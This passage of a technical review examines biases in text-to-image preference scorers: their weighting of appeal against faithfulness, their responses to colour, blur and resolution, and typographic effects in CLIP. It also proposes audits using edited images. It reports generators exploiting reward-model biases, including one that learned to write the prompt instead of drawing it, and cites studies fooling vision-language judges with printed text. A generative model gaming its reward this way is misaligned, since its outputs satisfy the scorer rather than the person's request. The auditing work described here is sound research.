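Ba and colleagues also trained a generator with their scores, which provides better evidence that people like the result. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the version trained with the combined score in 67.3% of comparisons against the untrained generator and 71.4% against a version trained with PickScore.

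### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers' measurements are compatible because they cover different prompts and mostly different scorers. The papers contradict each other if read as general claims about preference scorers, since one implies that scorers give visual appeal too much weight relative to faithfulness and the other implies too little.

Guo and colleagues prompt for an unattractive image, so an attractive one doesn't follow the prompt. Ba and colleagues' prompts don't specify the level of detail, and the richer image is supposed to contain everything requested plus extra detail. A scorer could give slightly lower scores for unrequested detail and also fail to reward requested blur.

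HPSv3 and HPSv2.1 did worst in Guo and colleagues' tests, but Ba and colleagues tested neither. Ba and colleagues' clearest evidence of a penalty comes from CLIP, which was not trained on preferences. Both studies tested PickScore and ImageReward. PickScore mostly picked the fitting image under anti-aesthetic prompts and the richer image in the triplets, so neither result supports a strong bias in PickScore in either direction. ImageReward did worse than PickScore in both studies.

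But the remedy could make the other problem worse, because HP scores images without using the prompt. If someone asks for a blurry street scene, a sharp image and a blurry one that both show the street may both get the maximum ICT score, and HP will then score the sharp one higher. Ba and colleagues show examples in which a generator trained with the ICT score keeps to simple shapes when the prompt says "simple", so the score does respond to some requests for plainness. They did not test it on requests for blur, noise or a bleak mood.

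Running both tests on the same scorers would resolve most of this. HPSv3 could score the plain and enriched images under the short prompts, and the combined score could rank the anti-aesthetic pairs.

### Benchmarks that label the two qualities separately

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced TIA2, an early benchmark that focuses almost entirely on faithfulness. It contains 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators labeled each image a good or bad match for its prompt, considering image quality only where it was poor enough to affect the match. By majority vote, 41.6% of the images were good matches.

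The results are areas under the ROC curve, calculated within each prompt and then averaged, so differences in level between prompts do not matter.

| Scorer | Mixed prompts (100) | Number of objects (150) | Two objects (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

Here the preference scorers judge faithfulness better than the models without preference training, whereas under anti-aesthetic prompts they judge it worse. With ordinary prompts and a single generator, the more appealing image is not systematically less faithful, so weighting appeal heavily causes fewer errors in judging faithfulness. The comparison also favors PickScore, because Kim and colleagues used one of the smallest CLIP models as the baseline, while PickScore started from a much larger one.

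Kim and colleagues also proposed a corrected score, TextNorm, which compares the image's score under its own prompt $p_0$ with its scores under similar but wrong prompts $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

$$r(p_0, x) = \frac{e^{s(p_0, x)/\tau}}{e^{s(p_0, x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(p_j, x)/\tau}}$$

In Su and colleagues' notation, every term contains the factor $e^{u(x)/\tau}$, which cancels. The corrected score therefore leaves out whatever the scorer adds for the image alone, including its appeal. With ImageReward and PickScore combined, it reached 0.788, 0.807 and 0.844 on the three sets of prompts. When Kim and colleagues used it to train a generator by reinforcement learning, human raters found the images much more faithful but somewhat worse in quality. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they tuned the method on alignment-first labels. A more direct reason may be that the reward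 no longer contained the part of the score that favours good-looking images.

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) test alignment and image quality on separate sets of image pairs. They considered beauty too subjective to label, so each quality pair contrasts a normal image with a distorted or blurred one. *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes a successor to HPSv3, reports that HPSv3 scores 69.0% on the alignment pairs and 97.6% on the quality pairs. HPSv3 is therefore very good at detecting blur and distortion, which helps it on these pairs but hurts it when the prompt asks for blur.

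The same paper introduces a larger dataset with two human labels, one for following the text and one for aesthetic quality. All images for a prompt come from one generator, Qwen-Image, so a scorer cannot do well by favoring images from a better generator. CLIP matches 51.8% of the aesthetic labels and 55.5% of the text-following labels. ImageReward matches 58.5% and 63.6%, and HPSv3 matches about 75% and 73%.

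HPSv3's figures are probably much too high, because the model was used to filter the labels. The developers discarded a human label when both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with it, which reduced the text-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. HPSv3 would have counted as wrong on every discarded pair. If the test pairs were filtered in the same way and at the same rate, its accuracy on the original labels would be about $0.733 \times 95/145 = 48\%$ for following the text and $0.745 \times 117/164 = 53\%$ for aesthetics, both close to chance. Surely some of the discarded labels were human mistakes, but not all of them.

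Even with clean labels of this kind, a benchmark that reports only two accuracies does not show how much faithfulness a scorer will trade for appeal. Suppose the prettier image is also the more faithful one in 70% of pairs. A scorer that judges only appeal would then get 100% on appeal and 70% on faithfulness, which could seem decent on both. Accuracy on the other 30% of pairs would reveal the problem, because the scorer would pick the less faithful image every time.

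*DyCoRM* (2026) comes closer to providing the data required for the regression. Its annotators compared each pair of images on several criteria chosen for that prompt and then gave an overall preference, so the data can be used to estimate how people weigh the criteria. The dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 judged criteria. However, it keeps a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed, which may remove many of the pairs in which appeal and faithfulness nearly balance. Those pairs are the most useful for estimating how much faithfulness people will trade for appeal. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also reports separate subscores for faithfulness and aesthetics, but a model makes the judgments. The model compares each pair twice, with the order of the images swapped, to detect position bias.

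## Testing colour, brightness, sharpness and detail

People who work with image generators often say that reward models give higher scores to saturated, high-contrast, highly detailed pictures. In an announcement, BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company Black Forest Labs calls oversaturated textures a known issue in text-to-image generation. But that remark is about generators, which can pick up the look from their training images as well as from a reward model. Claims about individual reward models vary, and some contradict each other. Simple formulas can change colour and sharpness, so an auditor can check these claims with pixel edits.

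### The edits and their units

The edits work best in the CIELAB colour system, which separates lightness $L^*$ from the colour coordinates $a^*$ (green to red) and $b^*$ (blue to yellow). A colour's chroma, $c = \sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}$, is its distance from grey. The edit strengths below are starting points.

| Feature | Edit | Doses | Side effect to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | multiply $a^*$ and $b^*$ by $k$ | 0.5, 0.67, 0.8, 1.25, 1.5, 2 | share of pixels outside the displayable range |
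| Brightness | scale $L^*$ to 0–1 and raise it to the power $\gamma$ | 0.5, 0.67, 0.8, 1.25, 1.5, 2 | lost differences in shadows or highlights |
| Contrast | move $L^*$ away from its average by a factor $k$ | 0.5, 0.8, 1.25, 2 | share of pixels forced to black or white |
| Sharpening | add $\lambda$ times the difference between the image and a blurred copy | 0.5, 1, 2 | halos along edges |
| Blur | Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ | 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 pixels at the scorer's input size | lower contrast |
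| Resampling | shrink by a factor and enlarge again | 2, 4, 8, 16 | depends on the resampling filter |

Applying these formulas directly to the red, green and blue channels would change colourfulness as well as the intended feature. A contrast stretch by a factor $k$ turns the difference between red and green, $R - G$, into $k(R - G)$, so the picture also becomes more colourful. Brightening with a gamma curve makes the picture less colourful. At $\gamma = 0.8$, a pixel with twice as much red as green ends up with only $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ times as much.

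A hue rotation is a good placebo for the saturation edit because it changes the colours but not their chroma. To match the two edits in size, the auditor can compare how far each moves a colour in the $a^*b^*$ plane. Multiplying a colour's chroma $c$ by $k$ moves it by $|k - 1|\,c$, and rotating its hue by an angle $\theta$ moves it by $2c \sin(\theta/2)$. A multiplier of 1.25 therefore matches a rotation of about 14 degrees.

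### How much colour people like

In *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance*, a study of software that colours black-and-white pictures, Mullery and Whelan (2022) measured how people respond to changes in colour. They made 65 recoloured versions of each of 20 photographs, keeping lightness fixed. Online workers saw a recoloured version next to the original, without knowing which was which, and rated from 1 to 5 how natural the colours looked. About 20 people rated each pair.

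One edit raised or lowered the chroma of the whole picture by one or two standard deviations of that picture's own chroma. A small increase raised human ratings, while a larger increase or any decrease lowered them. A scorer therefore has a prediction bias if its scores peak at more colour than human ratings do, or keep rising where human ratings fall, but not if it just shares people's mild preference for extra colour.

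To find the peak, the auditor can fit

$$\bar\Delta(d) = \beta d - \gamma d^2$$

where $d$ is the dose in standard deviations and $\bar\Delta$ is the average paired score difference. If $\gamma$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d = \beta / (2\gamma)$. The comparison needs the same edit for the scorer as for the people, and the multiplier in the table is a different one. It raises average chroma but also spreads the chroma values further apart, and Mullery and Whelan found that changing this spread in either direction lowered the ratings.

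The human curve is a limited standard. It locates the peak only roughly, because the study used steps of a full standard deviation, and it is based on ratings of naturalness rather than choices between two images under a prompt. The study never changed lightness, so it provides no curve for brightness, contrast or sharpness. An auditor has to collect people's choices to test those.

A scorer that ignores colour would also differ slightly from people's judgments. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a preference scorer trained on about 5 million votes. During training, its developers randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise to make the scorer less sensitive to these features. Its scores should therefore vary less with them, but it may not fully reflect people's real preference for a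 little extra colour.

### What generators learned from HPSv2 and PickScore

The most specific claims about colour and detail come from two related papers. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore favours dim, muted and simple images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added measurements.

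Both papers study inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. The researchers had a generator make 16 candidates for each prompt, used a scorer to find the best and the worst, and then trained the generator to favour images like the best over images like the worst. They did this with two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and asked the language model GPT-4 to rate the results. The ensemble in the table chose candidates by average rank across nine scorers.

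| Generator | Scorer used for training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 beat PickScore in all six comparisons, by 6 to 11 points on BrushNet but by about one point or less on FLUX.1 Fill. A second judge, Qwen3-VL, gave the same order, but its gaps on BrushNet were only 1 to 3 points.

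The table shows that HPSv2 led to brighter and more vivid images than PickScore did. The table has no row for the generators before training, so it does not show that PickScore favours dim and muted images. PickScore may also have made the images more vivid, but by less.

Another table from Yuan and colleagues does include the untrained generators, and its results are mixed. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, as expected if the two scorers had opposite preferences. But the same training raised FLUX.1 Fill's HPSv2 score from 27.48 to 27.53. Training FLUX.1 Fill on HPSv2's choices also raised its average PickScore from 22.33 to 22.36, slightly more than training on PickScore's own choices did.

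The training settings could also explain part of the gap. In their experiments with more data, Yuan and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each scorer. The learning rate for HPSv2 was 100 times higher than for PickScore on BrushNet and ten times higher on FLUX.1 Fill. If the rated images came from those runs, the models trained with HPSv2 may have changed more simply because their learning rate was higher.

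Even a clear result of this kind would be weaker evidence than scores for edited pairs, because the best and worst of 16 candidates differ in many ways at once. If candidates with a complete object in the masked area also tend to be brighter, a scorer that rewards only complete objects would still train the generator to make brighter pictures. Without the training or the judge, an auditor could measure the lightness and chroma of the chosen and rejected candidates. A direct test would be to change the brightness of individual candidates and score them again.

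The same tendency towards vivid colour can help one generator and harm another. Yuan and colleagues observed that HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images unnaturally vivid but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones. GPT-4's overall ratings are consistent with this. BrushNet scored higher with PickScore (82.7) than with HPSv2 (79.9), while FLUX.1 Fill scored higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2). This pattern would be expected if human preference rose with vividness up to a peak and then fell, with BrushNet starting near the peak and FLUX.1 Fill below it.

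### Reported colour casts

A scorer could also favour a particular tint, which is a separate matter from strong colour. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, list such tendencies for several scorers. (This Shen, who works at Tencent, is not the Shen of the inpainting papers.)

| Scorer | Reported tendency |
|---|---|
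| HPSv2 | reddish tones |
| HPSv2.1 | oversaturation |
| PickScore | purple images |
| ImageReward | overexposed areas |
| CLIPScore | underexposure |

They mention these as known biases that generators exploit in training, to explain why a new training method is needed. The list is best treated as hypotheses. It also fits poorly with the inpainting papers, because a preference for muted colours would be unlikely to lead to purple images, though the purple could be muted.

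To test for a tint, the auditor adds the same small shift to every pixel, $r\cos\theta$ to $a^*$ and $r\sin\theta$ to $b^*$, with $r$ at 5 or 10 units and $\theta$ in eight evenly spaced directions. The average paired score differences then go into the fit

$$\bar\Delta(\theta) = c_0 + c_1 \cos\theta + c_2 \sin\theta$$

Here $c_0$ is the effect of having any tint at all, and the vector $(c_1, c_2)$ points towards the tint that scores highest. Pure red lies at about 40 degrees and purple at about 330. The prompt should not mention a colour. The gamma edit is the right test for overexposure, with the share of pure white pixels as the artefact covariate.

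### Blurred and hue-rotated faces

Edited pairs provide direct evidence for blur and hue. As well as the skin edits, Xu applied two whole-image edits to the same 210 real faces, again with the prompt "a photo". One rotated all hues by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction without changing lightness. The other blurred the image at both ends of its scale, using Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ up to 3 pixels at one end and shrinking and re-enlarging at the other, so no setting sharpened the image.

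The results are fidelity indices, so a number is positive when the edit lowers the score and negative when the edit raises it. The last two columns convert the average change into the predicted chance that a person picks the edited image. For HPSv2, the conversion again relies on the assumption that Xu used unscaled scores. LAION-Aesthetics did not learn from pairs, so the conversion does not apply to it.

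| Scorer | Blur | Hue rotation | Chance of picking the blurred image | Chance of picking the hue-rotated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.436 | +0.032 | – | – |
| PickScore | −0.354 | +0.095 | 59% | 48% |
| HPSv2 | −0.013 | −0.004 | 79% | 60% |
| ImageReward | +0.162 | −0.040 | 46% | 51% |

None of the eight confidence intervals for the indices includes zero. LAION-Aesthetics penalizes blur by 0.44 points on its scale from 1 to 10, about six times its penalty for the skin edit. Dataset filters use cut-offs between 4.5 and 6.5, so a drop of that size could exclude many borderline pictures. PickScore instead gives strongly blurred faces higher scores, with its curve rising from a $\sigma$ of about 2. Xu describes this as a mild sign of reward hacking.

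On the training scale, HPSv2 has the strongest preference for blur of the three preference scorers, although its raw score changes by only 0.013. That change is comparable to the spread Mannering and colleagues found among HPSv2.1 scores for images from one generator and prompt. ImageReward scores images with rotated hues very slightly higher, and the difference is statistically clear.

HPSv2's response to blur is compatible with the inpainting papers, in which it favours rich detail. "Detail" there refers to complex compositions, and a crowded scene can still be blurry. Its successor, HPSv3, seems to treat blur differently, since it prefers the normal image in almost all MJ-Bench pairs where the other image is distorted or blurred.

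#### Why these results may not carry over

The faces come from FairFace, whose pictures are small crops from ordinary photographs. A 3-pixel blur removes much more detail from a small picture than from a large one. It may also hide noise, compression marks and skin blemishes, so PickScore and HPSv2 could be rewarding a cleaner picture rather than a softer one. Repeating the test on clean, high-resolution photographs would help show which explanation is right.

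The prompt also matters. A blurred picture fits the prompt "a photo" about as well as a sharp one does, but it doesn't fit a request for visible skin texture as well, so a scorer that takes the prompt as input might penalize blurring in that case.

Faces are also an unusual subject for a hue test, because Mullery and Whelan found that people strongly disliked medium and large hue changes in natural objects such as skin and foliage but tolerated them fairly well in painted surfaces and textiles. A street scene might therefore give a different human curve. The fidelity index averages the two directions of hue rotation, so a reward for pinker skin and a penalty for greener skin could largely cancel out. HPSv2's scores imply that 79% of people would prefer the blurred photographs, which would be surprising.

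### What a 224-pixel input can show

*FLUX 1 Krea*, a repost of an account by the image-generation company Krea, points out that many scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP that process images at 224 by 224 pixels. The software shrinks every picture to that size first, so these scorers never receive the full-resolution image.

For an image 1,024 pixels wide, each input pixel replaces about 21 original pixels, a block of roughly $4.6 \times 4.6$. The finest stripes that can remain visible repeat every two input pixels, or about nine original pixels. Single hairs and skin pores mostly disappear. Film grain that varies independently between pixels loses almost four fifths of its strength, since averaging 21 values divides random variation by $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$. The palette, lighting, layout and a blurred background remain visible, so the lower resolution hardly affects tests of colour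 and brightness.

It does affect tests of sharpness. A blur of width $\sigma$ on an image $W$ pixels wide has an effective width at the input of about

$$\sigma_{\text{input}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{224}{W}$$

so 3 pixels on a 1,024-pixel image become 0.66. An auditor who blurs large images by a few pixels may wrongly conclude that a scorer is indifferent to blur. Resampling follows the same logic. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image by a factor of 4 leaves 256 pixels of real resolution, which is still more than the scorer uses, so the score should hardly change. A factor of 8 leaves only 128, and the loss becomes visible.

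If a scorer with a 224-pixel input gives a 4,096-pixel version of a picture a higher score than a 1,024-pixel one, the extra pixels can't be the direct reason. The upscaling program may have strengthened contrast or edges enough to show at 224 pixels. The scorer's software may also shrink images without smoothing them first, which turns fine texture into false coarse patterns. To check, the auditor can shrink both versions to 224 pixels with the same good filter and score them again. If the gap in scores disappears, it came from the way the scorer's software resized the images.

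Standard CLIP software also scales the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, which discards 44% of a 16:9 picture. Some scorers' code pads or squashes the image instead. HPSv3's backbone, Qwen2-VL, accepts images of different sizes, but the software around it may still set a maximum size.

### Fine texture and blurred backgrounds

The size limit may help explain a result from the Tencent study. Shen, Li and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev towards greater realism and finer texture, and asked trained annotators and experts to rate the images. The share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%. On the same benchmark prompts, the average HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289 and ImageReward's barely moved, from 1.115 to 1.118. PickScore's rose from 22.67 to 23.04, which corresponds to a 59% chance of the new image being chosen over the old one. The HPSv2.1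 and ImageReward scores therefore barely reflected an improvement that people noticed easily. Some of the improvement may have been too fine to show at the models' input size, though the training could also have changed other things that lowered the scores.

Krea described LAION-Aesthetics as highly biased towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The description comes from its account of developing the generator FLUX.1 Krea, quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025). Krea released the generator on July 31, 2025, according to its news page. This is a developer's observation, not a controlled test, and Krea was presenting a model designed to avoid that look.

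The claim seems to conflict with Xu's finding that LAION-Aesthetics strongly penalizes blur. The later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, also warns that aesthetic and quality filters may classify a blurry picture as low quality even when the blur is deliberate. But Xu blurred the whole picture, including the face. Professional portraits often have a blurred background behind a sharp subject, and a scorer fitted to people's ratings could well reward that. Soft texture is harder to explain. In a large image, much of the texture is too fine to show in a 224-pixel input, so the scorer may instead respond to the lighting that often accompanies soft texture.

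An auditor can test this by using a mask to separate the subject from the background and making three copies of each photograph: one with only the background blurred, one with only the subject blurred, and one with everything blurred. If both Krea and Xu are right, LAION-Aesthetics will score the first copy higher than the original and the third copy lower. Ordinary blur spreads the subject's colours into the background and leaves a halo that no camera would produce. Filling in the area behind the subject before blurring avoids the halo.

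## Testing the effect of written words inside the image

Printing a word on a picture is as simple as changing its colours, but the word can also match the prompt. If the prompt asks for a bicycle, a scorer may rate a picture higher because it has "bicycle" written on it, whether or not it shows one. CLIP, the backbone of PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS, responds to written words in this way. There is much weaker evidence that the preference scorers do too.

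### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP learned to read as a side effect of its training task, which was to match images with their captions. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the image. For example, a shop's photograph of a book shows the title on the cover, and the caption repeats it. Matching the words is an easy way to find the right caption without recognizing anything else in the picture.

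*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. It credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the network was learning to read. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering that neuron. They called such tricks typographic attacks, and even photographs of handwritten words often worked.

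Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether the network stores a word's spelling separately from its meaning. Using only CLIP's image network, they matched photographs of places to pictures of written place names. With 365 names to choose from, the matches were correct in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 0.3% by chance, so the network connects written words with the things they name. CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings entered as text, with 61.8% accuracy among 20,000 options. Its training data probably didn't include most of those strings, so it must recognize letters to some extent.

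They then trained a projection, a linear map that discards part of the embedding, to remove information about spelling. Printing arbitrary strings on photographs had cut CLIP's accuracy at naming the object from 56.7% to 33.0%. The projection raised accuracy on the printed photographs to 40.6% but lowered it on clean ones to 50.4%. Information about spelling is therefore partly separable from the information CLIP uses to name objects.

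#### Captions that repeat the picture's text

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, traced the habit to the training data. (This Lin is not the lead author of the VQAScore work.) They ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion captioned images from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. About 55% of the images contained text, and 33% shared at least one word with their caption. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% if near matches are included to allow for recognition errors.

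LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28. Because CLIP can recognize text in images, this filter tends to keep pairs whose captions match the text in the image. In CC12M, a web collection assembled without CLIP, 37% of images contained text and only 6% of caption words appeared in the image. The gap between the two collections is in the direction this filtering would produce, though they differ in other ways too.

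Lin and colleagues measured how much the text in an image contributes to CLIP's score by removing the text and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a placebo, they filled areas whose shapes came from the text in other images.

| Version of the images with text | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.336 |
| All text removed | 0.297 |
| Placebo for removing all text | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption removed | 0.299 |
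| Placebo for removing shared words | 0.334 |

Compared with the placebos, removing all text lowered the score by 0.029, and removing only the words shared with the caption lowered it by 0.035. Text therefore raises the score when it matches the caption, while other text seems to have no effect or lower it slightly. The drop is not all bias, since the title is part of what a book cover shows.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on different selections of the data. With 12 million images, one model design recognized objects with 36.0% accuracy after training on a random sample, 40.9% after training on images without text and 12.9% after training only on images with text. Repeating the caption's words in the image lowered accuracy more than the presence of text itself. In a smaller experiment with 3 million images, training on images whose text shared no words with their captions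 gave 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. Training on images that contained every word of their captions gave 1.2%.

Finally, they trained a model on about 100 million images in which the software had found no text. They then tested how well this model and two existing ones matched pictures of single words on blank backgrounds to the same words as text. The average score was 0.163 for the new model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. CLIP's average was almost the same (0.322) for text-free web images and their real captions, so a bare word can match its text about as well as an ordinary picture matches its caption. This comparison is rough because the two sets of images were scored against different texts.

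Lin and colleagues conclude that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text than CLIP. Raw cosines from two models are not on a common scale, so the gap between 0.317 and 0.368 is weak evidence by itself. A stronger text bias in OpenCLIP would matter for preference scorers, because *ReNO* (2024) lists an OpenCLIP model as the backbone of both PickScore and HPSv2, although that model is larger than the one Lin and colleagues tested.

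### Five versions of one image

To test a reward model, an auditor can take a photograph of a red bicycle against a wall and make four edited copies. One has the words "red bicycle" on a white patch on the wall, one has unrelated words, one has scrambled letters and one has an empty patch. The patch has the same size and position in every copy, and the lettering has the same font and height. The auditor gets the unrelated words by swapping text between photographs, so "red bicycle" also appears on a picture of a lighthouse. Each string then serves once as the prompt's words and once as unrelated words, so any effect of the string itself cancels out.

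The auditor scores all five versions under a prompt that asks for no text, such as "a red bicycle against a wall", and again under one that adds a sign reading "red bicycle". Two contrasts under each prompt $p$ give most of the answer:

$$\text{reading} = s(p, x_{\text{prompt words}}) - s(p, x_{\text{unrelated words}})$$
$$\text{layout} = s(p, x_{\text{scrambled}}) - s(p, x_{\text{empty patch}})$$

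The reading contrast is positive if the scorer matches written words to the prompt, and the layout contrast is positive if it gives higher scores to pictures that look like posters, labels or covers. The numbers below are invented and are average score differences from the unedited photograph, in standard deviations.

| Version | Scorer A, no text requested | Scorer A, sign requested | Scorer B, no text requested | Scorer B, sign requested |
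|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patch | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Scrambled letters | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Unrelated words | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Prompt's words | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Only Scorer A's score depends on which words appear in the image. When the prompt doesn't ask for text, Scorer A has a reading contrast of 0.8 and a layout contrast of zero. Scorer B has a layout contrast of 0.5 and a reading contrast of zero, even when the prompt asks for a sign, so it doesn't score a correct sign higher than a wrong one. Comparing only the unedited photograph with the one showing the prompt's words would miss this difference, because both scorers rate the second image higher.

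Scorer A's higher score for the requested sign could still come from plain word matching, because the longer prompt contains "red bicycle" twice. A prompt for a red bicycle beside a sign that reads "OPEN" is a stricter test. That prompt contains both "OPEN" and "red bicycle", but only "OPEN" belongs on the sign. A scorer that follows the request will score a picture with "OPEN" on the sign above one with "red bicycle" on the sign, while a scorer with bag-of-words behaviour may give either picture the higher score.

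An audit can also test whether a written word can substitute for a missing object. The auditor writes "bicycle" on a photograph of a car and compares its score for the prompt "a bicycle" with the score of a bicycle photograph that has no text. If the car photograph ever scores higher, best-of-n selection can pick an image that lacks the object named in the prompt.

The lettering has to remain legible after the scorer resizes the image. Letters 40 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel image shrink to about 9 pixels at an input size of 224, and words near the edge of a wide picture may be cropped out. Testing several letter sizes will show how the effect on the score changes with size. Prompts for stop signs, newspapers or branded cans don't belong in the group that asks for no text, because those objects normally carry words.

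LAION-Aesthetics never receives the prompt, so it can't match words in the image to the prompt. It could still favour graphic layouts, because its training data included people's ratings of logos.

### Measurements on alignment scores and judges

The scrambled-letter control has a published precedent. Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, compared programs that draw scientific figures from captions. They suspected that some programs earned high CLIPScores by copying words from the caption into the figure. To check, they replaced every letter in the figures with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and scored the figures again. (Their version of CLIPScore used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP.)

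Before the text was scrambled, the program AutomaTikZ v2 outscored the paper's own TikZero by 15.8 to 10.1 (scores multiplied by 100). Afterwards it led by only 8.0 to 7.2, so most of its advantage came from matching strings. But human-made figures also lost about half their score, and the labels in those figures belong there. An auditor therefore can't use the drop after scrambling to measure bias without knowing how much of the text the figure should contain.

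In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models that rate how well an image matches its instruction. They generated 500 images with DALL·E 3, often from deliberately altered instructions so that many images did not match the original instruction. Then they printed one of three texts on each image: the whole instruction, one keyword from it, or the words "Reference Image". They also tried edits without words, including a black border. The table shows the average change in rating, calculated from their results for five kinds of subject. The keyword test omits outdoor scenes.

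| Judge | Average before editing | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Whole instruction | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.82 | +0.13 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL show the clearest evidence of responding to what the words mean, since the instruction raised their ratings and the unrelated words did not. The instruction raised LLaVA's ratings the most, but LLaVA also gave higher ratings to images marked "Reference Image". A black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's ratings more than the instruction did, so its response to the instruction may have little to do with the words.

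The printed phrase "Reference Image" is an imperfect control. Hwang and colleagues chose it because it hints that the picture is a correct answer, which makes it more than neutral text. It is also shorter than a whole instruction, so it covers less of the picture. Printing the instruction with scrambled letters would fix both problems. Hwang and colleagues also told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes to the image, but the printed instruction still raised its ratings by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% without the warning.

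These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The weakness is common, though. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading written words lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

Hwang and colleagues did not test VQAScore, which also relies on a vision-language model. VQAScore asks the model whether the image "shows" the prompt. This wording could worsen the bias, since an image with the prompt printed across it does show the prompt in one sense.

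### What is known about preference scorers

The controlled measurements above establish the effect in CLIP, a backbone, and in some vision-language judges, but not in PickScore, the HPS series or ImageReward. The evidence for those scorers is less direct because it comes from generators that developers trained or compared using them.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes training the generator FLUX.2-dev with a preference scorer and two checklists. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems in the 205 failures its developers examined. In one picture, meaningless strings appeared on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. The developers attribute this to the reward models, but the reward had several parts, so the result does not identify which one was responsible. Garbled strings don't match any words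 in the prompt, so they are better explained by a reward for visible lettering than by a reward for showing the prompt's words, unless the generator was trying to write those words and failing.

*StepX-OPD* (2026) reports how often generators add text to images when the prompt doesn't call for any, how often that text repeats a word from the prompt, and each generator's average PickScore. Because the generators differ in many other ways, this comparison can't isolate PickScore's response to the words. The paper also describes a vector-graphics generator by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that learned during reinforcement learning to write out the prompt instead of drawing the scene.

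The effect could plausibly go in either direction. A preference scorer starts with CLIP's ability to read, and even a small remainder of that ability could matter. On HPSv2's training scale, the drop of 0.029 that Lin and colleagues measured would correspond to a 95% predicted chance that a person picks the image with its text intact. If only a tenth of the effect survived preference training, the figure would still be 57%. But annotators have probably rejected many images because of ugly or misspelled lettering, and a scorer could have learned from those choices to penalize text. Preference training can also introduce new tendencies, as Mannering and colleagues found with attractive faces. Only running the five versions through each scorer will show which influence is stronger.

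### Why credit for requested words is not a bias

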